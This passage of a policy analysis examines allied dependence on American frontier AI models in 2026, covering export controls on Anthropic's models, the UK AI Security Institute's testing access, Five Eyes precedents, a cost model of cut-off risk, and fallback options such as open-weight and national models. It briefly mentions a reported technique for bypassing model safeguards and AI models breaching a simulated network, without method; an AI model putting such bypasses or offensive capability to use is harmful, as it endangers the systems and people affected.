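- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone could obtain the technique.

The Amazon technique would score low on at least the first of these if Anthropic's own account is right, because existing models could do the same work. A similar scale could be useful in an allied agreement. The supplier would keep the right to suspend a model immediately for a severe bypass, but would have to give notice before acting on a minor one.

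### What it took to lift the June order

Washington lifted the controls after Anthropic changed the product and made new commitments. The company trained an additional filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised US agencies expanded early access to its most capable models, faster reports of misuse, dedicated staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the end of the licence requirement to these security commitments. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed about access by foreign nationals, the subject of the order.

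Allied governments had no part in this settlement. To regain access, Australia could set up a security service after 1948, and New Zealand could at least have changed its policy on ships. In June 2026 allies had no leak to investigate and had broken no rule, so they could only lobby while the supplier and its government negotiated. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Reuters that the partial return on 26 June was a practical interim step but did not settle how companies could release new models widely.

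Anthropic could also have challenged the order in court. Microsoft has promised European customers that it would sue if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. But RUSI notes that a company already in trouble with Washington has little leverage to refuse. A lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the 18 days the controls lasted.

The next suspension could last longer for allies because it may not apply to Americans. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If Anthropic had had such controls in June, its American customers would have kept Fable 5 and had much less reason to press for its return. Mythos 5 gives some support to this concern, since selected American organisations waited two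 weeks for it and foreign ones waited months.

### AISI and the September request

The dispute over AISI began when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. Similar American organisations did get access, according to a Financial Times report cited by ITPro. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes concern in the institute and elsewhere in the British government. Anthropic reportedly gave AISI no explanation.

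When journalists asked about Mythos 5.1, the British government pointed out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AISI's access therefore differed between two American companies in the same fortnight, and the obstacle did not yet apply to every new model.

On 24 September it became public that the White House had asked for American agencies to test first. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior official told Politico that this had been American policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is compatible with AISI's earlier tests if American agencies had always tested first and AISI had followed before release. In that case, the September request would have made the existing order much more harmful to Britain, because a long American review could leave AISI no time to test before release.

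Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic declined to submit a model. Stan names only Mythos 5.1 as withheld, so it is unclear how many tests AISI missed.

The request had no published legal basis, and it reportedly ended informally too. The Straits Times dates the first news of the reversal to 11 October. Two days earlier, President Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents, which fits the administration's softer line on safety at the time.

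Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced on 12 October that AISI would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. The Telegraph reported that he had lobbied for the change, but he credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which brought ministers and technology executives together. The summit explains how the two sides came to talk, but not what persuaded Washington.

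When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit. He was confident only that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models.

So far, AISI has received new models before their release. It tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released them in November, as did METR and Frontier Design, two evaluators outside government. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, a Turkish report from December, says OpenAI confirmed that AISI had also examined GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. It is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

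Britain would have missed the December results. AISI had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger defences than its earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. AISI expected the test to remain difficult for months. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in 5 hours and 18 minutes, for about US$50. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 had failed in every attempt. The models ran without their cyber safeguards, and the simulation had no skilled security team trying to stop them. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used the results to advise organisations to take vulnerable systems offline.

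Later in October the British government announced another £120 million for AISI, its AI testing institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money could make the institute more useful to American developers.

### The interruptions compared

| Case | Legal basis | Notice | Scope | Duration | Route back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 1985 | US policy decision; formal suspension of ANZUS duties came later | Months of argument over ship visits | Mostly military intelligence; signals intelligence largely continued | More than 24 years for full restoration | Gradual cooperation on other matters, with the nuclear-free law still in force |
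| Ukraine, March 2025 | US policy decision | Very little | American intelligence and some commercial satellite images | About a week | Ukraine accepted a ceasefire proposal |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Export control letter to one company | None | All foreign nationals; in practice, all customers | 19 days for Fable 5; up to five months for direct foreign use of Mythos | New safeguards and company commitments to the US government |
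| AISI, September 2026 | Informal White House request | None in public | New models from two companies, before release | About six weeks from the release of Mythos 5.1 to the announced reversal | British lobbying and a change of American policy |

The AI interruptions were far shorter than New Zealand's, but a few months matter more for a model than for an intelligence relationship. Anthropic had expected the head start from the first Mythos to last only six to twelve months. A foreign defender who waited five months for Mythos 5 or its successor could have lost much of a similar head start.

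New Zealand also kept the most integrated part of the partnership, the signals intelligence work that its partners would have missed. Neither AI case followed this pattern. In June the United States cut off AISI along with everyone else, although the institute had helped test the safeguards in question, and in September it restricted the testing itself.

### Whether Five Eyes membership helped

Five Eyes membership did not visibly shorten the June suspension. British and Australian users regained Fable 5 on the same day as users in India and Brazil. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* noted that organisations in the four Five Eyes countries other than the United States were in Anthropic's programme by 2 June. The order ten days later made no exception for them, and on 26 June none of them was on the list of organisations allowed to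 use Mythos 5 again.

The September case is less clear. Britain recovered its access within weeks, but published accounts credit a minister's lobbying and a royal summit, and do not mention the intelligence partnership. A country without close ties to Washington might still have waited longer or received no answer. President Trump also met Prime Minister Andy Burnham at the United Nations on 22 September, two days before the request became public, but the meeting evidently did not settle the matter.

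AISI's expertise probably helped Britain more than its Five Eyes membership did, as with Mythos Preview in April. METR and Frontier Design, which are not part of any government, tested Anthropic's November model alongside AISI, so a useful tester can get early access without an alliance. The October reversal also concerned only AISI, not the testing bodies of other Five Eyes members.

NSA staff had early access to Anthropic's models and could have secretly passed findings to GCHQ through existing channels while AISI and allied companies were cut off. If they did, Five Eyes membership reduced the effect of the interruptions for a few intelligence officials, but not for the hospitals, banks and power companies that needed the models to repair their own software.

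## Dependence when a partner builds no frontier models

A Five Eyes partner that lost access to American intelligence would still have its own intelligence service. An ally that trains no frontier models and lost access to American ones might have only weaker or older models left. A cut-off would therefore hurt the ally more than it would hurt the Five Eyes partner, so the supplier could demand more in exchange for continued access.

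### What a partner keeps when intelligence stops

Every Five Eyes member collects signals intelligence, employs linguists and analysts, and keeps archives of what it and its partners have produced. If the NSA stopped sending reports, GCHQ could still tap cables in Cornwall and compare the results with decades of older material.

The smaller partners would still lose a lot, since they receive far more than they supply. But the people who remain can move to cover the worst gaps, and they stay skilled because they do the work every day.

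If an ally with no frontier developer lost access to a foreign model, it would keep its data, the software it had built around the model, and staff who know how to use such systems. Those staff could not build a replacement model. An intelligence analyst who loses one source can work harder on another, but extra effort would not let a bank's security team recreate Mythos. If the ally had fine-tuned the model on the supplier's servers, it would probably lose that work too.

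### What access is worth when it can stop

A simple calculation shows how a fallback and the risk of a cut-off affect what a partner would pay. It uses four quantities, measured in arbitrary points per year:

- *A* is the value of a full year of access.
- *B* is the partner's outside option, meaning what it could get from the best alternative if it never bought access.
- *q* is the chance of a cut-off in any one year.
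- *L* is the net loss in a cut-off year, after counting anything the partner salvages with a substitute.

With probability 1 − *q*, access lasts and the partner gains *A*. With probability *q*, access stops and the partner loses *L*. On average, relying on access is worth *A*(1 − *q*) − *qL*. The partner could have had *B* without it, so the most it would pay is:

*A*(1 − *q*) − *qL* − *B*

If *A* = 100, *q* = 0.1 and *L* = 150, access is worth 90 − 15 = 75 on average. A partner with an outside option worth 60 would pay up to 15 for access, and one whose outside option has fallen to 30 would pay up to 45.

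| Yearly chance of a cut-off | Most it would pay with a good fallback (*B* = 60) | Most it would pay with a poor fallback (*B* = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 70 |
| 10% | 15 | 45 |
| 20% | Nothing; it would refuse access even if it were free | 20 |

A state that ends its home programme to save money therefore allows a supplier to charge it 30 points more for the same model and service. But a 10% risk of a cut-off in any year lowers what either partner would pay by 25 points, because in one year out of ten the partner loses both the value of access and the further 150.

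The partner with the good fallback stops buying once the yearly risk passes 16%, while the partner with the weaker fallback continues until 28%, so the latter will accept a less reliable supplier as well as a higher price.

These figures are upper limits on the price. Competition between American developers would keep the actual price lower, although one government order could stop all of them from supplying the partner. If supplier and partner split the gain evenly, the price would be 7.5 with the good fallback and 22.5 with the poor one. A home programme that raises *B* from 30 to 60 would then save the partner 15 points a year, so the lower price alone would justify keeping the programme if it cost less than that.

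Suppliers also have a reason to be reliable. If a credible promise cut the risk from 10% to 2%, the partner with the good fallback would pay up to 35 instead of 15. The company collects that money, but the US government controls much of the risk, so Anthropic would gain from a guarantee that only the government can give.

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of the four quantities for a real ally. The calculation also leaves out several things that matter:

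- *L* and *B* are linked. A partner with a poor fallback salvages less in a cut-off, so its *L* would probably be higher. If *L* rose to 180 when *B* fell to 30, the ceiling would be 42, not 45.
- Cut-offs differ in length. Foreign users lost Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026, about a twentieth of a year.
- Reliance grows. A ministry that has used a model for five years has usually forgotten how it worked without one, so *L* rises over time.
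- The supplier can choose *q*. It may threaten a cut-off to win an argument about something else.
- A government may fear a rare disaster more than its average cost suggests, and would then pay less for risky access or more for a fallback.

An ally can also give minerals, data-centre sites or changes to its laws, instead of money, in exchange for access. A supplier that knows the ally has no alternative can ask for more of them.

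### The case for managed dependence

Managed dependence means accepting reliance on a foreign supplier and bargaining for secure terms. In the calculation above, the aim is to lower *q* while leaving *B* mostly unchanged. Merchant recommends it for Australia because she thinks any money spent on *B* would be wasted.

She argues that importing American models is cheaper than building a worse one, and that a lagging model would be too far behind to replace them if they became unavailable. She compares a model with those that competitors and adversaries use, so one that does a task well can still leave its owner at a disadvantage. If Mythos-like abilities spread to attackers, in her view, defenders with a weaker model could not find and repair enough security flaws.

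Cost strengthens the case. Merchant gives a figure of US$500 billion for frontier development, and the United States Studies Centre forecasts that training one frontier model will cost more than US$1 billion by 2027. The two figures are compatible because a training run is only a small part of staying at the frontier, which also takes data centres, staff, experiments and a new model every few months. In 2024 Belfield projected that a run would cost US$10–100 billion within a decade if past trends continued, and that the computers for it would typically cost about ten times as much as the run.

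Merchant also rejects two ways to avoid the cost. One is to bet on a new kind of AI that needs less computing power. She thinks it would probably also work better with more computers and skilled people, and might arrive after other countries had already taken the gains. The other is to own the data centres and rent the models, which would only swap dependence on an American cloud company for one on an American chip supplier. She would keep domestic computing for sensitive work and otherwise buy whatever is cheapest.

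The first half of Merchant's argument is hard to dispute for Australia, because it lacks the private capital for a frontier project and its pension funds have to seek high returns. The second half is weaker because she treats a substitute as useless unless it matches the frontier. A hospital that uses AI to summarise records would be much better off with last year's model than with none, and even in cyber defence, a weaker model finds some flaws. A fallback worth 30 or 40 points still reduces the loss if access is cut off, and it lowers the price in ordinary years. Merchant leaves out that second benefit when she compares building with importing.

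Keeping a fallback also fits her view that a close ally should not threaten to withhold anything. An Australian open-weight system would make Australia less desperate without depriving the United States of minerals or intelligence.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

The cheapest fallback is an open-weight model, which a state can download before any cut-off.

Common estimates put open models some months behind the best closed ones, but RUSI considers the evidence for those estimates open to challenge. A single number would also hide differences between tasks. On cyber security tests, RUSI finds the gap has narrowed sharply and some open models are close to the frontier. Closed models are still better at the hardest part of the work, reasoning about how to exploit a flaw.

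How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier also determines which fallback is better. Suppose the lag stays at six months, and an ally holds a copy of the best closed model when access stops. For the first six months, that copy is better than any open-weight model the ally could download. After that, new open-weight releases overtake it, because the copy gets no updates. With a three-month lag, they would overtake it after three months. An ally facing a short interruption should therefore prefer a closed copy, and one facing a long interruption should be ready to switch to open-weight models.

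This works only while developers keep publishing their models. Merchant warns that as competition between the great powers grows, developers may have little reason to give away their strongest systems, and governments may forbid it. A state would keep the versions it had already downloaded, but they would become outdated.

Another difficulty is that the most advanced models, open or closed, are all American or Chinese, according to *IA : Mistral tente de revenir dans la course avec son nouveau modèle* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP on Boursorama. Merchant rules out China as a source for Australia's security work and most important economic uses. Other states are less strict. RUSI notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Running downloaded weights on isolated servers keeps a state's data away from the developer, but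 testers could still miss a weakness the developer had trained into the model.

Downloaded model weights are also useless without machines to run them. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, more than a single AI chip can hold in memory. A government would need many multi-chip systems to serve thousands of staff. Merchant points out that Australia has no second platform to back up the Amazon cloud planned for its Top Secret material.

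An ally can also prepare its staff and the software around the model. RUSI cites a Chinese state-sponsored group that automated most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. The group combined a commercially available model with scaffolding of its own, the software that gives a model tools and breaks a job into steps. A defender's scaffolding could keep working after a cut-off if its engineers had already made it work with more than one model.

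### Britain's industry plan

A British model is in development, though for a narrower purpose than the leading American models. Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026) reported on 8 June that Cosine, a London company founded in 2023, would develop Lumen Sovereign. "Sovereign" here means that the model can run entirely on the customer's own machines, under British control.

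The companies that signed memoranda of understanding on the project include Babcock, BAE Systems, BT, Leonardo UK, Lloyds, the London Stock Exchange Group, NatWest, PwC, Telefónica Tech and Thales UK. The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE* adds HSBC. The companies will help decide what the model is for, how secure it must be and who governs it. Neither account mentions a promise to buy it.

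In *Why the UK needs its own ‘Frontier’ AI model*, the arms company BAE Systems says it wants AI for cyber protection and for analysing data from the sensors that guard British airspace. It also wants to be able to change the model quickly when a new threat appears. A foreign supplier could refuse such changes or take months over them, so there is a reason to own a model even if access to foreign ones never stops.

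The government supports Cosine through its £500 million Sovereign AI programme, which also funds other companies. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* describes Lumen Sovereign as a coding model due in late 2026 and presents it as a response to the loss of Fable 5. But the coalition was already public four days before Fable 5 was cut off, so the plan must have come from earlier worries about dependence.

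The model was still in development in late October, according to *Sovereign AI for Central Government*, a post by the trade association techUK that promotes Telefónica Tech's part in the project. The post advises departments to choose a sovereign model where control matters most and commercial models elsewhere. This is more modest than replacing American AI, and more realistic on the available budget.

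Cosine describes the model as "frontier", but independent tests will have to show how good it is. A competent coding model would still meet one of the most urgent needs in a cut-off, repairing software. It would be much less useful to a ministry that had lost a general assistant or an intelligence agency that needed to analyse foreign documents.

### Cohere and Mistral

Canada is the only Five Eyes partner of the United States that has bought a large stake in a general AI developer. On 29 October 2026 the Toronto company Cohere announced the first part of a funding round that could reach C$7 billion. BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E* reports that the Canadian government will invest C$1.6 billion in stages tied to milestones. Cohere told BetaKit it had secured most of the C$7 billion. Germany's Schwarz Group leads the round, which would value Cohere at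 C$35.7 billion.

Cohere (2026) says it will spend part of the money on the computers needed to train "frontier‑level enterprise models". The word "enterprise" supports Merchant's view that the company has turned towards business services. Cohere has about 300 customers, including banks and telecommunications companies, for whom control over data can matter more than having the highest-scoring model.

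Cohere is also merging with the German developer Aleph Alpha. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the combined company will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. The merger was still in its final stages at the end of October. Canada has therefore chosen to share the cost of its fallback with a state outside the Five Eyes. Britain, Australia and New Zealand could become customers, but they would have no more say over the company than any other customer.

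France's Mistral is further along with a model that others can download. In September it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, in a round led by Samsung and co-led by the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). On 6 October Mistral presented its largest model, the trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4, and said it would publish the weights on 27 October. Users of the earlier preview depended on Mistral's own service, so they had swapped an American supplier for a French one and would need a copy of the weights to be free of both.

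Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk* (2026) reports Mistral's claim that Large 4 significantly outperforms every open-weight model from the United States or Europe. The comparison excludes Chinese models, which have led the field. StartupCafe's *Startup-ul francez Mistral lansează un nou model de inteligenţă artificială* adds that Mistral admits to trailing the most advanced systems in some areas, including programming. The results are preliminary and come from the company, but the admission is fairly credible because it goes against Mistral's own interest.

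Mistral's training figures give some idea of what a fallback costs. The company used 4,000 Nvidia chips for two months, or about 5.8 million chip-hours, so the computing would cost about US$29 million at an assumed US$5 per chip-hour. No state could build Large 4 for that amount, because it excludes salaries, failed experiments and earlier models. Even so, a model somewhat behind the frontier can cost far less than US$500 billion, and a state deciding on a fallback should compare its budget with the cost of such a model.

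Mistral and Cohere may still be falling further behind, as Merchant judges, despite their new funding. OpenAI raised US$122 billion early in 2026, about 36 times as much as Mistral did in September. The United States Studies Centre lists France, India, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates as countries that have spent billions on domestic AI, and reports that none had matched the leading American or Chinese models by mid-2026. It nevertheless credits these programmes with giving their countries more choice, more skilled people and a reserve if another supplier fails, all of which improve a country's outside option.

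National developers also depend on other countries. Mistral trained Large 4 on American-designed chips, and Nvidia is an investor in Cohere. An American ban on new chips would leave their finished models running but could slow development of the next ones.

### Joining an American-led project

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* offers a third option besides buying access or building alone. Allies would help pay for a frontier project led by the United States and run with private companies, and would receive access as members.

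His main model is the F-35 fighter. Allies joined that programme in three tiers according to how much they paid, and the tier determined how much technology they received, which contracts their companies could bid for and how early they got aircraft. The AI project would start with a pilot:

1. The members agree on funding, private partners and a site, and order the next generation of AI chips in advance.
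2. The project builds a computing cluster and trains a frontier model, with risk assessments and tests before, during and after training.
3. Members get access, either by sending requests to the central project or through licensed bodies in their own countries that hold the weights.
4. If the pilot succeeds, the members pay for larger clusters and models, and private and national projects could eventually join.

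Licensed bodies could adapt the model for local uses and serve their own country's users. Someone would have to monitor them to prevent copying and dangerous changes, and Belfield suggests a new international AI agency for this. This version of membership would give an ally much more than a subscription does.

The United States would host its clusters on American soil, put its own agencies in charge of security, and make the final decisions after informing or consulting its allies. Belfield expects Washington to reject voting rules that would let allies outvote it. Allies would rely on their ability to object and, ultimately, to leave.

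Belfield thinks the threat to leave could give the allies some bargaining power because they control much of what a frontier project needs. The Netherlands makes essential chip-making machines and Taiwan makes the chips. Britain and Canada have skilled researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap electricity. If the United States excluded them, they could pool these assets in a rival project, which would at least slow the American one. But he considers this a second-best option of doubtful credibility. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for protection against China, so they could hardly leave America's most important technology project.

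The proposal also has little to offer Washington as long as American companies can raise the money themselves. Belfield compares three kinds of project and ranks the allied one first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, but last for feasibility. The F-35 programme's notorious delays and overspending are a discouraging precedent for a technology that produces a new generation of models every few months.

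Two precedents show what can happen to a junior member. In one, which Belfield mentions in a footnote, Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, and the United States denied them access to the weapon after the war. On 1 August 1946, less than five months after the two signals intelligence boards signed the UKUSA agreement, President Truman signed the law that ended the sharing. Close cooperation on intelligence did not protect Britain's access to another strategic technology.

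Britain then built its own atomic bomb, with a programme that could draw on scientists who had worked on the American project. It tested the bomb in 1952 and hydrogen weapons in 1957. The United States resumed nuclear weapons cooperation in 1958, partly because Britain now had something to exchange and partly because the Soviet launch of Sputnik the year before had made Washington keener on allied science. In the terms of the calculation, Britain's *B* had risen. This is the best historical argument for preserving domestic expertise, although a first atomic bomb was within Britain's means and a frontier model may not be.

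The other precedent is from the F-35 programme itself, from which the United States expelled Turkey in 2019 for buying a Russian air defence system. Turkey says it had paid about US$1.4 billion, and it has received none of the aircraft. Turkish companies also made hundreds of parts, and American officials expected to keep buying some of them until 2022. The difficulty of replacing these suppliers made the separation slow and awkward for the United States but did not prevent it.

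### What each course leaves after a cut-off

The table assumes that the United States stops all access overnight but does not interfere with machines or chips that the partner already controls.

| Course | What still works the next day | What happens if the break lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Managed dependence, with remote access | Data, staff skills and surrounding software, but no model | Recovery depends on diplomacy or on finding a substitute |
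| Managed dependence, with closed weights on the partner's servers | The last version the partner received | The copy falls behind with every new American release |
| Open-weight models installed in advance | A weaker model, at full capacity | The fallback improves for as long as developers keep publishing |
| A national developer | A weaker model and the people who built it | The developer can train better models if it can still get chips |
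| Membership of a US-led project, with remote access | Staff experience from the project, but no model | The partner loses its investment and may join a rival project |
| Membership of a US-led project, with weights held by a licensed body | The last version, plus staff experience | The copy ages, but its former project staff could help to build a successor |

A partner that relies on remote access has no working model if that access is cut off, whether it is a customer or a member of the project. A political promise can make a cut-off less likely, but it doesn't replace the lost model. For critical uses, managed dependence therefore also requires a fallback model installed on the partner's own systems, which open-weight models make affordable even for New Zealand.

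The right fallback depends on how long the interruption lasts. If it lasted 19 days, a national developer could not train a new model in time, so a hospital or power company would need a weaker one that it had already installed and tested. If it lasted several years, old copies would lose most of their value in cyber defence, and an ally would need people who could build or adapt new models. These people take years to train and tend to move abroad when a government closes its programme in favour of cheaper imports.

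## Resentment among excluded and lower-ranked allies

European governments and parliaments have complained about the Five Eyes since at least 2000, and in 2026 some of them complained about access to American AI models. They mostly kept cooperating with the United States on both, because they needed its intelligence and its models.

### The Echelon inquiry

Echelon was the reported name of a system the Five Eyes used to intercept communications around the world, mainly those sent by satellite. In July 2000 the European Parliament set up a temporary committee to investigate it. Britain was then a member of the European Union, so the committee was partly asking whether one member state was helping to spy on the others.

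According to a history published by the European Parliament (2014), the NSA, the CIA and the State and Commerce departments cancelled meetings with a delegation from the committee that visited Washington in May 2001. The delegation did meet a congressional intelligence committee and a former director of the CIA.

On 5 September 2001 the European Parliament (2001) resolved, by 367 votes to 159, that the system's existence was "no longer in doubt". It also concluded that some of the press had exaggerated the system's reach, since the five states could tap only a small part of the world's cable and radio traffic. The most serious accusation was that American agencies passed European companies' secrets to American competitors. The agencies did intercept European companies' communications, officially to detect bribery, but Parliament noted that nobody had substantiated a case of commercial misuse.

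The European Parliament called for an agreement under which Europe and the United States would each protect the privacy of the other's citizens and companies as they did their own. It also called on Britain and Germany, which hosted a listening station at Bad Aibling in Bavaria, to permit further American interception from their territory only if it complied with the European Convention on Human Rights. However, members left out a recommendation that Britain explain its part in UKUSA.

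Six days after the vote, the attacks of 11 September turned attention to terrorism. In November 2002 Parliament complained that the Commission and the member governments had not responded adequately. Parliament's own history of the affair, written 12 years later, describes it as "largely forgotten". The EU strengthened its data protection law over those years, but Parliament had no power over the five governments, and Britain stayed in UKUSA.

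### Germany and the no-spying agreement

Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 revealed that the NSA was spying in Germany, a close third-party partner. Zawilska-Florczuk and Frymark (2014), in *The NSA*, a commentary from a Warsaw research institute, call this the largest crisis of confidence between Germany and the United States since the Iraq war. They explain that Berlin did not break off cooperation because it wanted to keep benefiting from the American agencies' technical lead, but on terms closer to those of the Five Eyes.

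A German delegation went to Washington on 5 August to ask for a no-spying agreement, more than two months before reports that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. DW's *Merkel knew 'no spy' agreement with the NSA was a no-go* (2015) cites government documents showing that the Americans agreed only to consider the idea. Merkel's chief of staff nevertheless announced on 12 August, about six weeks before a general election, that the Americans had offered an agreement, and her spokesman said two days later that there would be one. Some of the later disappointment therefore came from German announcements of an agreement that Washington had never promised.

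Berlin also wanted a written ban on mutual spying, which even the Five Eyes lacked. Deeks (2014), in *No “No Spy” Agreements?*, found nothing in the declassified UKUSA text that bans members from spying on one another. The Canadian government described a "long-standing convention" against targeting one another's communications. President Obama's review group on surveillance likewise found no formal agreements, only understandings, based on decades of familiarity, with a very small number of governments.

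The same group recommended exploring similar understandings with other close allies. Candidates would need shared security objectives, honest relations between senior officials, and intelligence services that already worked together against important targets. Germany could plausibly claim to meet all three, but the conditions were so general that Washington could refuse it without contradicting them.

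According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, US Director of National Intelligence Dennis Blair had earlier planned to follow his proposed agreement with France with a similar one for Germany. The White House blocked the French agreement before he could pursue the German one.

The talks had failed by May 2014, when Merkel visited the White House. Obama again ruled out a no-spying agreement with any country, and Merkel still saw differences over proportionality, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Germany fail to reach surveillance agreement* (2014).

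In July a new scandal broke when an employee of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, was reported to have sold about 200 secret documents to the United States. Snowden had strong public support in Germany, and Merkel had until then been fairly successful in keeping the dispute from becoming an anti-American campaign (Carnegie Endowment, 2014). On 9 July the American ambassador offered Berlin an intelligence-sharing agreement resembling that of the Five Eyes, according to *U.S. Offered Berlin 'Five Eyes' Pact. Merkel Was Done With It* (2014), but Merkel's government still decided to ask the CIA's station chief to leave. The offer came only when Germany was about to retaliate, and it reportedly concerned sharing, so it may not have included the limits on spying that Berlin wanted.

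Germany interrupted its cooperation with the NSA once. In April 2015 it emerged that the BND had spied on European politicians and companies for the NSA for more than a decade, using phone numbers, email addresses and other search terms that the NSA supplied. The next month, the BND stopped passing on internet data from Bad Aibling because the NSA would not justify each of its requests (The Register, 2015).

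The joint surveillance had resumed by January 2016, according to Reuters' *German spies revive internet snooping work with US* (2016). The station was important for watching Middle Eastern countries in crisis (DW, *Germany, US restart joint spying service*, 2016), so both governments had a reason to end the dispute. Germany could demand reasons because it was supplying data the NSA wanted, whereas a government that only buys access to a model has nothing comparable to withhold.

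### ENISA's wait for Mythos

ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, was not among the first users of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. After the EU lobbied for access, Anthropic proposed in late May to give it to ENISA, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The two sides then spent months negotiating what kind of access ENISA would get and how much. The American export controls of June complicated the talks, and the position of foreign institutions stayed unclear even after Washington lifted the controls.

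On 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, three months after Anthropic released the model to selected partners. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By then Mythos 5 had a successor, version 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

The EU was never wholly dependent on Anthropic's decision, since the Commission had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber by July. In October ENISA was also testing how well models from the French company Mistral could find, repair and exploit software flaws, according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026).

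It is unclear how much the wait weakened European security, because European organisations are often slow to fix flaws they already know about. ENISA surveyed companies that run IT systems for other organisations and found that 45% took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026), which reports the survey, notes that attackers can exploit a newly disclosed flaw within days. Customers of the slowest companies would have gained little if ENISA had found a flaw a few weeks sooner. But ENISA also expects AI to produce reports of flaws faster than many organisations can check and fix them, and earlier access would have given the agency more time to prepare.

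### The Ankara summit and other allies

NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after Washington lifted the export controls. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, drew on Politico's reporting to describe European frustration just before the meeting. Allies had been demanding access to Mythos, which only a few countries, including Britain, had been able to evaluate at first. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that NATO had to adapt because AI was "fundamentally changing the threat landscape". Stanciuc expected the official programme to barely mention access. NATO could not have granted it, because that decision belonged to Washington and the companies.

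Several close partners may not even have attended the formal meetings. In February, The Kyiv Independent's *US reportedly presses allies to block Ukraine from full participation* relayed a Politico report that the United States opposed inviting Japan, South Korea and two Five Eyes members, Australia and New Zealand.

Canada and New Zealand made a mild joint request by signing up to the August communiqué's commitment on "timely access to frontier models". A.J. Bhadelia, an executive at the Canadian AI developer Cohere, told Axios that governments would join Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative, and work with American AI where they could, but that "We'll build around what we can't". Cohere has a commercial interest in that view, but Canada later invested in the company, which fits what he said.

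The United Arab Emirates was more openly critical. Omran Sharaf, its assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, told Axios in July that trusted partners should help set the controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed". He still attended the November ceremony where his country signed the San Francisco Declaration, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026), which lists Japan and South Korea among those present.

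The EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica in late June, while the export controls were still in force. Like Germany after 2013, these governments lost trust in Washington and became more interested in having alternatives, but they were no less interested in working with it.

### RUSI's critique and the case for small groups

In a June article for RUSI, its researcher Louise Marie Hurel argued that decisions about access were moving into a closed national security process. She accepts that there are good reasons to release powerful models in stages and to vet their users, but she objects to a few people setting the tiers by criteria nobody else can see. She expects this to lead to fragmentation, exclusion and capture.

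Every company and government defines access differently, and those who are refused have no recourse. ENISA's long negotiation with Anthropic is an example. But differences between companies also helped the excluded, since the EU could use OpenAI's cyber model while it waited for Anthropic's, and AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in the same period that it missed Mythos 5.1. A single list of approved countries would be simpler, but a country left off it could lose access to every American model at once.

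Hurel says the American rules exclude every other country. She predicts that this will encourage governments to build their own models or rely on open-weight models, including Chinese ones.

Capture is the danger that governments will shape what AI companies offer, because each company has to negotiate alone. A shared industry standard might have given OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to refuse the September request to withhold models from AISI, but it would not have helped Anthropic in June, when the order was legally binding.

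The security case for starting with a small group is nevertheless strong. Stanciuc reports that in a government test, Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours. The United States had good reason to want time to repair such flaws before many more people had the model. A supplier can also vet 50 organisations more carefully than 5,000, and each additional user adds a login that someone could steal.

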